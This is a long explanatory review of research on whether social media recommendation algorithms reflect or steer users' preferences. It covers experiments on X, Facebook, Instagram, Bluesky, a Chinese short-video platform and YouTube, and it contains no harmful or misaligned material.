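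The researchers traced the clash to replies. People mostly liked posts that fitted their values, but they often replied to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to 404 Media's report on the paper, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but they could still dominate the ranking. Under X's 2023 weights, one reply counted as much as 27 likes, so replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight if every other interaction were a like. X may have used different weights by the autumn of 2024.

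*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, which partly funded the study, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This is true of replies but misleading about engagement as a whole, because likes are much more common and mostly go to posts people agree with.

Both sides of the dispute can use this result. The feed did reflect behaviour, since people had written those replies, but the replies were a small and unusual part of what they did. If X had given likes more weight, the same behaviour would probably have produced feeds closer to users' values. X's choice of weights therefore determined which part of their behaviour the feed reflected, which supports a mild form of the steering view.

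The study was observational and did not test whether changing the weight on replies would reduce the clash. The paper goes further and describes "runaway feedback loops of increasing value misalignment". To establish that, researchers would have to show that feeds drift further from users' values over time and that users' replies cause the drift.

The clash was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Without the underlying figures, it is hard to know how much this matters. If the measure was a correlation, a fourfold difference could be −0.04 against −0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, or −0.4 against −0.1, which would be serious.

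The first-person account attributes the difference to Democrats' replies, which clashed with their values more than Republicans' replies did. Epstein was more cautious when he spoke to 404 Media, and said that X may simply have more right-wing content. X may instead have promoted posts about tradition and order to everyone, which would probably clash more with Democrats' values even if they never replied to anything. That would also be consistent with *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which found in a 2023 experiment that X's ranked feed made users' opinions more conservative.

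X may have fixed part of the problem. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, its former head of product, agreed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but wrote that "this is no longer true". He said X had found that angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. In July, it had boosted the reply prediction fifteenfold for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The weights X published in August still counted one reply as ten likes, so X hadn't stopped favouring replies altogether.

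### Feeds built from users' values

Some of the same researchers have also built a feed that ranks posts by each user's values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4o, score every post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. Each user has a weight between −1 and 1 for every value, and the feed ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores. For example, a post that scores 6 for caring and 2 for dominance gets 6 − 2 = 4 points for a user whose weights are 1 for caring and −1 for dominance, and −4 for a user with the opposite weights.

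In the first experiment, in March 2025, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of feeds made from their own "For You" posts, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they held strongly. In 76.1 per cent of trials, they picked out the feed that contained more of that value, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They always recognised feeds ranked by the preservation of nature, but did no better than chance with "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other people.

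In the second experiment, 250 people could set the weights themselves with sliders. They found the results harder to recognise when they combined several values, though the difficulty levelled off as they added more. The order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's order. The average correlation between the two (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.06, which means they put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53 per cent of the time.

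That figure is weak evidence that X's ranking ignores people's values, because a randomly shuffled feed would have a correlation of about zero too. In addition, all the posts came from the "For You" feed, so X had already predicted that the user was likely to engage with them.

The recognition test shows that the method works as intended, but not that people would like the result. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that what people want to see may differ from their personal values, and the same doubt applies to the study of X users. A nurse who cares most about looking after people may want to spend her evenings watching boxing. She may also want to see posts from people who would cut hospital budgets, even though they clash with her values, because she thinks it her duty to argue with them. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people which tweets they wanted to see.

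### Choosing between algorithms

If neither clicks nor surveys reliably show what users want, platforms could let people choose their own algorithm. Australia's parliament passed online safety laws with a provision on algorithms in November 2026, after a campaign to let users decide whether to have a recommendation feed at all. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that the campaign has since moved to Britain.

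People would have to be able to tell which algorithm serves them better. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether they can, using lotteries in place of posts in a laboratory experiment. Each lottery could pay $0, $5 or $10, with different probabilities. An experimenter can first measure how much someone dislikes risk and then calculate which lotteries they should prefer, whereas on a real platform nobody knows the user's preferences in advance.

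One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. The other also took into account what each lottery would cost an imaginary platform. For example, someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the money would rather have an 80 per cent chance of $10 than a certain $5, and the first algorithm ranks the two in that order. But the risky lottery costs the platform $8 on average and the certain one only $5, so the second algorithm puts the certain $5 first.

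Participants made ten choices with each algorithm. They tended to pick lotteries near the top of the list, and the lotteries they chose with the second algorithm paid less on average. They could then pay to change their chances of getting each algorithm for the last ten choices.

On average they were willing to pay for the better algorithm, but those with more to gain from it weren't willing to pay much more than those with little to gain. Schleef concludes that offering people a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them.

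This may not apply directly to feeds. Ten rounds is short compared with years of using an app, and people may find it easier to tell whether they are enjoying a feed than whether a list of lotteries suits their attitude to risk. Schleef's estimates of what each person had to gain also depend on a measure of risk aversion. If that measure was inaccurate, people's willingness to pay would look less connected to their gains than it was.

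YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, from the summer of 2026, reports that 46 per cent of Americans said they preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44 per cent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 per cent chronological ones.

If algorithms reflect what people want, this is unsurprising, because people who like what the algorithm gives them will use it more. But heavy use may also have changed what people like. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. A single poll can't show whether the heavy use or the liking came first.

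Age complicates the comparison further, since the preference for chronological feeds is much stronger among older people. In an earlier American poll, YouGov found that adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51 per cent to 30. Only 38 per cent of that age group had preferred them in March 2023. The increase could mean that the algorithms improved, that young people got used to them, or that new people had entered the age group.

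Better understanding doesn't seem to explain why younger people prefer algorithms, either. Chung (2026), in *Confident kids, cautious elders*, writes that younger people are more confident than older people about how algorithms work, but not more knowledgeable.

People also answered different questions in the polls and the tweet study. Someone can, without contradiction, prefer an algorithmic feed in general, want fewer of the political posts it selects, and wish they spent less time on it. Which of these preferences counts as "what users want" depends on the decision a company or government has to make.

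### When users train the feed

Many users know that the algorithm learns from their clicks and try to influence it, which makes those clicks harder to interpret. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who wanted to see less of something would "like other things such that these show up less".

Suppose a man enjoys videos of people losing their tempers in supermarkets but doesn't want his feed to fill up with them. He scrolls past the next one and likes a video about bread that he barely watched. The log of his activity now shows an interest in baking and none in supermarket arguments. That is wrong about what he enjoys in the moment, but it may reflect what he wants his feed to become more accurately than if he had watched and liked whatever he enjoyed.

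This weakens the simple contrast between behaviour and stated preference, because some behaviour is a way of stating a preference. It also makes the logs harder to interpret. This man uses likes to request more of something, while another user may tap the heart on whatever makes her laugh, so a model that treats all likes the same way will be wrong about one of them. Users also don't know whether their efforts to influence the feed work, since they are guessing at how the system responds.

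Some platforms now let users make such requests openly. *How to train your algorithm* (Leech, 2026) describes a feature that Instagram launched in the United States in December 2025, which shows people the topics their video feed is tuned to and lets them edit the list. That month, Meta announced a test on Threads in which anyone who posted a message beginning "dear algo" would get more of what they asked for. Users had already been writing such messages as a joke.

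The Threads requests are temporary, and anyone can read them if the profile is public. Someone who would happily watch celebrity gossip in private may therefore ask for posts about architecture. Edits to a private list of topics are probably better evidence of what people want, but they cover only topics, so users can't ask for political posts that are less angry.

### Which preferences should count

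A survey that asks people about their own feeds also takes everyone else's behaviour as given. A student might want £40 to give up Instagram for a month, because her friends would carry on making plans there without her, but also be willing to pay £10 for everyone at her university, herself included, to give it up together. Her first answer implies that Instagram is worth a lot to her, while her second implies that she would rather it didn't exist. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues have asked students both questions about TikTok and Instagram in their work on what they call collective traps.

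Answers like hers would be evidence that people's continued use of the platform doesn't show they are glad it exists. We would learn less from them about its algorithm, because she is staying for her friends and might feel the same about an Instagram that showed every post in chronological order.

When a person's preferences conflict, Kleinberg and colleagues define those of system 2 as the real ones. There is a good case for this, because people who regret an evening of scrolling endorse those preferences themselves. But survey answers aren't a direct measure of system 2's preferences, as the reader who clicks on gardening but asks for foreign news shows. Participants in the tweet study may also have been tired from answering questions about 20 tweets in a row.

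The simulated feed built from stated preferences gave readers what they had asked for, including as many attacks on their opponents as before. Even a perfect measure of what each reader wants would leave out what the people in the posts want, so satisfying readers' preferences can't fully justify a feed.

Michael Bernstein, senior author on the study of values on X, told Stanford HAI that feeds should neither favour confrontation nor "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with". As one option, his team has proposed promoting posts that appeal to values shared across political divides. Users might come to like such a feed, but the simulation gives little reason to think they would ask for it. A company that adopted it would have to defend it by its effects on how people treat each other, and measure those effects separately from user satisfaction.

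## Experiments that change the feed on live platforms

Researchers can test how a feed affects people's opinions or how they treat each other by randomly giving some users of a live platform a different feed and comparing the groups weeks or months later. Unlike the simulations, these experiments involve real users with real friends and habits.

### Facebook and Instagram during an election

In the autumn of 2020, academics working with Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, ran such an experiment on more than 20,000 users of each platform. For three months around the American presidential election, some of these users got posts in reverse chronological order while the rest kept the ranked feed. Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

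People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from politically moderate friends. The researchers detected no change in these users' political attitudes, including affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

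This result fits the view that recommendation algorithms reflect what people want. But most of these users had been using ranked feeds for years by 2020, and three months may have been too short to undo any earlier influence on their opinions.

Researchers also dispute which algorithm the experiment tested. Around the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that these changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed that the experiment compared with the chronological one. Guess and colleagues defended their study in a published reply.

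Suppose, for illustration, that 6 in 100 posts are misleading in Facebook's usual ranked feed, 4 in the ranked feed under the emergency measures, and 5 in a chronological feed. An experiment during the emergency would show that ranking reduces misinformation, while the same experiment in an ordinary month would show that ranking increases it. The objection therefore leaves the comparison valid for that autumn but makes it a poor guide to Facebook's usual algorithm. It also weakens the finding on attitudes, because if the measures made the ranked feed milder, the two groups' attitudes were less likely to differ.

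### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Taking an algorithm away from people who have used it for years doesn't show how the algorithm affects people who start using it. Gauthier and colleagues tested both turning the algorithm off and turning it on for users of X in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers didn't need the company's help.

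The researchers recruited American users through the polling firm YouGov. At the start, 76 per cent were using X's default ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

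The table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations (SD), compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Positive numbers mean more engagement or more conservative views.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
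| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. A shift of 0.12 SD would move a person in the middle of the range of opinion past about 5 per cent of other users. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

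The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds, and a language model to classify them, to see what the algorithm promoted. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the ranked one. The share of liberal posts differed less, at 32.0 and 33.0 per cent. Posts by news organisations made up 26.7 per cent of the chronological feed but 11.3 per cent of the ranked one, while the share from political activists was 21.5 per cent in the chronological feed and 27.3 per cent in the ranked one. The ranked feed still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, partly because 46 per cent of the participants were Democrats.

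These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the algorithm only reflects existing preferences, because users were randomly assigned to it and their opinions then shifted. They fit better with the view that it steers users, but they don't show whether the shift came from the owner's aims or from an objective that rewards engagement. At the time of the experiment, Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months, but he didn't endorse Trump until about a year later. Gauthier and colleagues cite a finding by Huszár and colleagues that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company.

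In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the shift was a by-product of promoting the most engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative in that setting. Posts in the ranked feed averaged almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which fits his explanation. If he is right, the same algorithm could push opinion leftwards in another country or year. X has rebuilt its ranking since 2023, so the direction of the shift on X may also have changed.

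### Whether followed accounts explain the difference

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it introduces people to accounts that they then follow. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. The share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was also 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turned the algorithm off again would therefore keep seeing those posts. People who had used the algorithm for years would already follow such accounts, so turning it off would change little.

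Their results for each of the four groups give this explanation some support.

| Measure at the end of the study | Stayed on chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
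| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which all had recent experience of the algorithm and look much alike. We would expect this pattern if the algorithm changes people's opinions once and the change lasts.

However, no group switched the algorithm on and then off. Participants who were new to the algorithm were still using it when they completed the final survey, so nobody knows whether their opinions would have lasted without it. The evidence that switching it off changes nothing comes from different people, who were already using it when the study began.

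The people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default algorithmic one. They were slightly older, more often had a degree and more often used X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. People who have avoided the algorithm may respond to it more strongly than people who are used to it.

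The difference between the two directions is unlikely to be due to chance, although its cause is uncertain. The group that began on the ranked feed was three times as large as the other, and the P value for its combined attitudes implies a margin of error of about 0.04 SD either way. That is small enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 SD back towards liberal views within seven weeks.

The evidence on followed accounts is more limited, because only 2,387 participants shared usable account data, and 556 of them had begun on the chronological feed. In that group of 556, the rise from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent means about ten more people followed a conservative account. The comparison of chronological feeds uses the 599 participants who ran the browser extension at the end, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 percentage points.

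Even with better data, the experiment couldn't show that the accounts people newly followed changed their opinions, because the researchers randomised which feed people saw, not which accounts they followed. The posts the algorithm showed them each day may have changed their views, and they may have followed a few activists as a side effect. To test this, researchers could switch the algorithm on for everyone, switch it off again, and restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half. If the effect depends on the new accounts, only the people who still follow them should keep their new opinions.

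### What a lasting effect would mean

A lasting effect is what the self-sustaining view predicts, but an effect can last without sustaining itself.

Suppose a user followed ten activists because the algorithm had shown her their posts, and then she turned the algorithm off. If she unfollows a tenth of those remaining each month and finds no replacements, about three are left after a year, so the algorithm's effect lasts for months but fades. Now suppose the activists she follows also repost others like them, and that each month she follows two new activists for every ten she already follows. Even if she still drops a tenth each month, she follows about 31 after a year, and the number keeps growing without the algorithm.

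Gauthier and colleagues collected each participant's list of followed accounts only once, after the final survey, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities. Their results are also compatible with a version of the reflection view. Nobody forced people to follow the activists or to keep following them, so the algorithm may have helped some conservatives find accounts they would have liked all along. This explains the follows better than it explains the change in people's opinions on Ukraine.

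### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching between X's feeds changes several things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published a revised version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

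The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged each participant's ranked feed before it appeared on the screen. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this overcame a seemingly insurmountable obstacle to studying platforms without their cooperation. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes that threaten democracy, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

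The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American X users. After three days with everyone's feed unchanged, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. The table compares each group with its own control group.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
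| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, reported within the feed (0–100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, reported the day after the study (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, reported within the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, reported within the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues note that Americans' feelings towards the other party have cooled by about two points over three years. The comparison gives a sense of the size of the effect, but not of how long it lasts. The estimates are also imprecise. The gain of 2.1 points could plausibly be as small as 0.2 or as large as 4.1, so it would be unwise to conclude that adding a few hostile posts cools feelings as much as removing nearly all of them warms them. By the final survey, the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant.

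These results may be compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's algorithm had no effect on affective polarisation. Removing nine-tenths of all hostile posts probably changes a feed's hostility much more than switching between X's ranked and chronological feeds does. If the larger change moves feelings by only two points, switching feeds might move them too little to detect. The removal experiment shows that hostile posts can make people colder towards the other side, but not that X's ranking does so overall, because its baseline was X's ranked feed rather than an unranked one.

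Whether a company would adopt the change depends partly on how it affects engagement. The first version of the paper reported no significant differences in time spent, likes or reposts, but the published study found that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. A system that maximised total engagement might therefore keep hostile posts near the top.

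An algorithm might raise hostile political posts without favouring hostility itself. In the first version, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. An algorithm could therefore raise all political posts, including the hostile ones, because they draw engagement. A company might then be able to demote hostile political posts and promote moderate ones in their place with little loss of engagement.

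The extension rearranged posts only after X had ranked them, and X's algorithm presumably kept learning from what participants did. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts had fewer chances to reply to them, so the algorithm might eventually have shown them fewer such posts. If so, a short intervention could have a lasting effect through this feedback loop. To test this, the researchers would have had to compare the groups' unaltered feeds for some weeks after the extension stopped working.

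### A redesigned feed on Bluesky

Bluesky is a social network similar to X that shows posts in chronological order by default and lets outsiders build their own feeds. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), William Brady and colleagues tested complete ranking systems there over the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. *Nature* reviewed their plans before they collected the data, which made it harder for them to pick favourable outcomes afterwards.

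Their software collected about 20 million posts over the eight weeks and estimated which ones each participant was most likely to engage with. It then ordered the posts by a rule that depended on the participant's randomly assigned group. The researchers had a degree of control over the ranking system that people outside a company seldom have, and they knew that nobody had changed it halfway through.

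Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes how the engagement-based feed favoured moral, emotional and toxic posts, as well as posts that praised the reader's own side or attacked the other. Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, reports that this feed increased moral outrage. A redesigned feed with more varied content reduced the amplification without worsening people's overall experience.

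In the weekly surveys, participants also estimated what share of all posts on Bluesky was toxic political content, and how acceptable other users would find such posts from them. These estimates matter because people may behave as they think others do. Suppose 3 per cent of posts on a network are toxic, but ranking makes them 15 per cent of what a user sees. She may conclude that hostility is normal there and start writing hostile posts herself. Her posts would then appear in other people's feeds and mislead them in the same way.

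A self-sustaining loop could begin with a small group of hostile users whose views few others share. To establish that this happens, researchers would have to show that people post differently when their beliefs about what is normal change, and that their posts then change the beliefs of others. An experiment on scattered individuals is poorly suited to testing the last step, because most of the people who read their posts aren't taking part.

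People enjoyed the redesigned feed about as much, which is encouraging, but the study's rules limit what this finding can show. Brady and colleagues required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. They measured enjoyment by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "I look forward to engaging with content on BlueSky". People who found the new feed a little duller might have given similar answers but, if free to, gradually stopped opening the app. Participants in the X study were freer to come and go, and those with less hostile feeds spent less time on the platform.

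### A sleep reminder that kept people up

The clearest evidence of how a feedback loop responds comes from the temporary campaign mentioned earlier, which was meant to make people use an app less. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a bonus to these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The bonus stopped for each user after they had received one clip.

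The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The bonus affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user received in a day, and only 18 per cent of the treated group got a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Yet during the campaign the treated group used the app 14.75 per cent more at night and 2.18 per cent more overall.

| | Night use | Total use |
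|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| Later weeks | +3.6% to +6.9% through week 8 | About +0.8% to +1.0% through week 6, then no detectable difference |

The weekly estimates for the campaign differ slightly from the daily ones above. Two checks suggest the effect came from the altered feed. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. didn't change their behaviour, and viewing of live streams, which the ranking bonus didn't cover, didn't increase.

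The researchers also estimate that people who saw a reminder because of the bonus used the app 93 per cent more at night. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers divided the increase by the average night use of the whole sample, a third of whom never opened the app in those hours. The people who saw reminders were already awake and probably used the app at night much more than average.

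The proposed explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and, because it seldom showed them any, had little data to correct the estimate. The reminders supplied that data, the recommender changed these users' feeds, and the new feeds kept them watching after the campaign ended. The researchers call this "forced exploration".

The share of games videos in users' feeds rose from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent, a relative increase of 3.9 per cent, and stayed higher for the next eight weeks. Anime and sports also gained, while books, cars and news fell. Of the 38 categories, the ones that had appeared most often alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds before the campaign tended to gain most. People also became more likely to watch what the platform recommended, but this increase didn't tend to be larger in those categories. The researchers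 take this as evidence that the recommender had learned something, and that the clips hadn't simply advertised celebrities to viewers.

Some details fit this explanation less well. Celebrity videos, which the recommender had supposedly undervalued, gained only 1.5 per cent during the campaign and 0.6 per cent afterwards, much less than games. The researchers also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates were largest for this group, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

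Time of day may also be a simpler explanation for part of the shift. People probably watch different things at three in the morning than at noon, perhaps more games and fewer videos about property. If the reminders led some people to stay up later, their feeds would have contained more night-time material, and a week of late nights could have become a habit. The researchers argue that habit alone would not have reshaped feeds in such an orderly way. Comparing treated and untreated users' feeds at the same hour of the day would help settle the question.

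A brief change to the ranking had effects that outlasted it and went against the campaign's stated purpose. Nobody planned this result, which fits the self-sustaining view. But the platform earns its money from engagement and ranks videos by predicted viewing, likes and shares, so the loop moved in the direction its objective rewarded. The experiment can't show whether users were glad to be awake, because it didn't measure their well-being.

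### Changing the feed for only some people

In the sleep experiment, what the recommender learned from treated users could also have changed the control group's feeds, which would hide part of the campaign's effect. The researchers think this bias was small because only a tenth of users received the treatment.

The more serious problem with the other experiments is that they left the rest of the platform unchanged. About 54 million American adults say they use X, according to the philosopher Belén Laspra, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues covered roughly one in 11,000 of them. An activist with 100,000 American followers would have had about nine participants among them. He would hardly have noticed if some of them stopped seeing his posts, and would have kept writing for the ranked feed.

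If X changed the feed for everyone, that activist might lose much of his audience. He could respond by writing less angrily, which would make the full effect larger than the experiments suggest. Or he could learn to write angry posts that the new ranking doesn't classify as hostile, which would make the effect smaller. People's sense of what is normal on the platform could also change once everyone they talked to had the new feed. An experiment that alters a few thousand feeds can't show which of these would happen, or even whether its estimate is too high or too low for a change to everyone's feed.

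A platform could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning different rankings to whole communities, such as cities or language groups whose members mostly read each other. Writers in each community would then face a changed audience and have a reason to adapt. The platform would need many communities, because two cities can differ for reasons other than the ranking, and it would have to run the experiment long enough for writers to notice the change.

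## Measuring the recommender's share of what people consume

Platforms and their critics often want a simpler number than these experiments provide, the share of what people watch, read or buy that is due to the recommender. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that about 80 per cent of Netflix viewing starts from a recommendation, a figure that dates from a 2015 paper. That share doesn't measure how much less people would watch without recommendations, because a log of plays doesn't record what they would have done otherwise.

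*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves, notices a hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. Anyone counting clicks would credit the recommender with her visit to the hat's page, but she might have searched for a hat anyway. Such counts had suggested that recommenders generate 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity. The paper argues that the true effect is probably smaller, possibly much smaller.

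Suppose 100 shoppers click on a recommended hat, and 70 of them would have found one on their own. The recommender caused 30 visits, but the log records 100 visits from recommendations. The log can also undercount the recommender's effect. If a shopper sees the hat, closes the page and searches for it the next day, the log records a search, although a recommendation prompted it. To correct either error, researchers have to estimate what people would have done without the recommendation. Much of the work on how to do this concerns YouTube, which journalists had accused of radicalising its viewers.

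### Test accounts and browsing records

One approach uses automated accounts that imitate viewers. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) trained such accounts by having them watch videos of a particular political ideology. They then recorded what YouTube put on each account's homepage and where the "up next" recommendations led from a given starting video. Audits of this type found that an account that only follows the recommendations gets increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false videos.

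Because the researchers choose everything the account watches, they know exactly what YouTube is responding to. But the account has no tastes and never skips a video, so the audit shows what YouTube would recommend to a viewer who accepted every suggestion.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues, in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. On average, people didn't watch more extreme videos as a session went on or as the months passed, as they should have if recommendations drew them towards such videos. Their viewing of these videos also closely matched what they read on other websites, where YouTube's recommender had no direct influence.

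*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined browsing data with a survey of 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group, who had scored high on racial and gender resentment, accounted for most of the exposure to alternative and extremist channels. They often subscribed to the channels or reached them through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw or followed recommendations for the channels.

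YouTube recommends more of a channel's videos to people who subscribe to it, so the recommender contributed to the subscribers' viewing, but only after they had chosen to subscribe. The survey can't show how they first found the channel. Someone who subscribed in 2017 after following a recommendation would look the same in 2020 as someone who had searched for the channel by name.

YouTube had also changed its recommender in 2019, and claimed that this cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" from recommendations by 50 to 70 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the change may explain why they found recommendations leading so few people to such videos. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the earlier system that critics had complained about.

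### Why the two methods disagree

Research found that YouTube recommended extreme videos to test accounts but didn't lead more real people to watch them. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) showed with a simple simulation that these findings, though seemingly at odds, could both be true of the same recommender.

Their simulated platform has 600 users, whose politics range from far left to far right, and 600 videos. There are 200 centrist videos, 125 each on the left and right, and 75 each on the far left and far right. Each video has a fixed value for each user, and the extreme videos are valuable to only a few of them. To recommend videos to someone, the system finds the ten users whose histories are most like hers and picks 20 videos that they have watched and she hasn't.

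In the first simulation, a new user chose at random from each list of recommendations, as a test account might. If she started with one far-right video, the far-right share of her recommendations rose from about 13 per cent to about 17 per cent over 20 steps. Users who started elsewhere also saw more and more of both extremes. In the second simulation, users were more likely to choose the videos they valued more. Those who started in the centre rarely saw or chose extreme videos.

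What people consume depends heavily on how they choose from their recommendations, as an invented example shows. Suppose a list of 20 videos includes three from the far right. A test account that chooses at random picks a far-right video 15 per cent of the time. A centrist who values each of the other 17 videos 20 times as much, and chooses in proportion, picks a far-right one with probability 3/(3 + 17 × 20), or less than 1 per cent. Since the recommender learns from her choices, her later lists will probably contain fewer far-right videos.

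Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say that a recommender amplifies a topic for users if they watch more of it than they would by choosing from the whole catalogue according to their tastes. By this definition, the recommender in the second simulation reduced the consumption of extreme videos on average. But the baseline is a viewer who knows every video. On the real YouTube, people without recommendations have to know what to search for, and might never discover a channel they would enjoy. A recommender could therefore introduce many people to extreme channels and still count as reducing the consumption of extreme videos.

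The simulated users' tastes also never change, so the model can't be used to test whether recommendations make people more extreme. The researchers tested only one set of parameters and compare their result to an existence proof, since it shows that the explanation is possible but not that it applies to YouTube. The explanation doesn't depend on politics either. They point out that videos about Japanese carpentry might follow the same pattern, because they too appeal strongly to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

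### Bots that start as real people

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined test accounts with browsing records. They chose the histories of 125 YouTube users from a panel of 87,988 Americans who had shared their desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022. Of the 125, 32 mostly watched centrist news and 93 watched varying amounts of far-right news. Far-right histories made up about 1 per cent of the sample they chose from, so the researchers deliberately oversampled them.

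For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

For centrists, the four bots ended up watching similarly moderate videos. For people who watched far-right news, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers. A smaller test with far-left users gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect.

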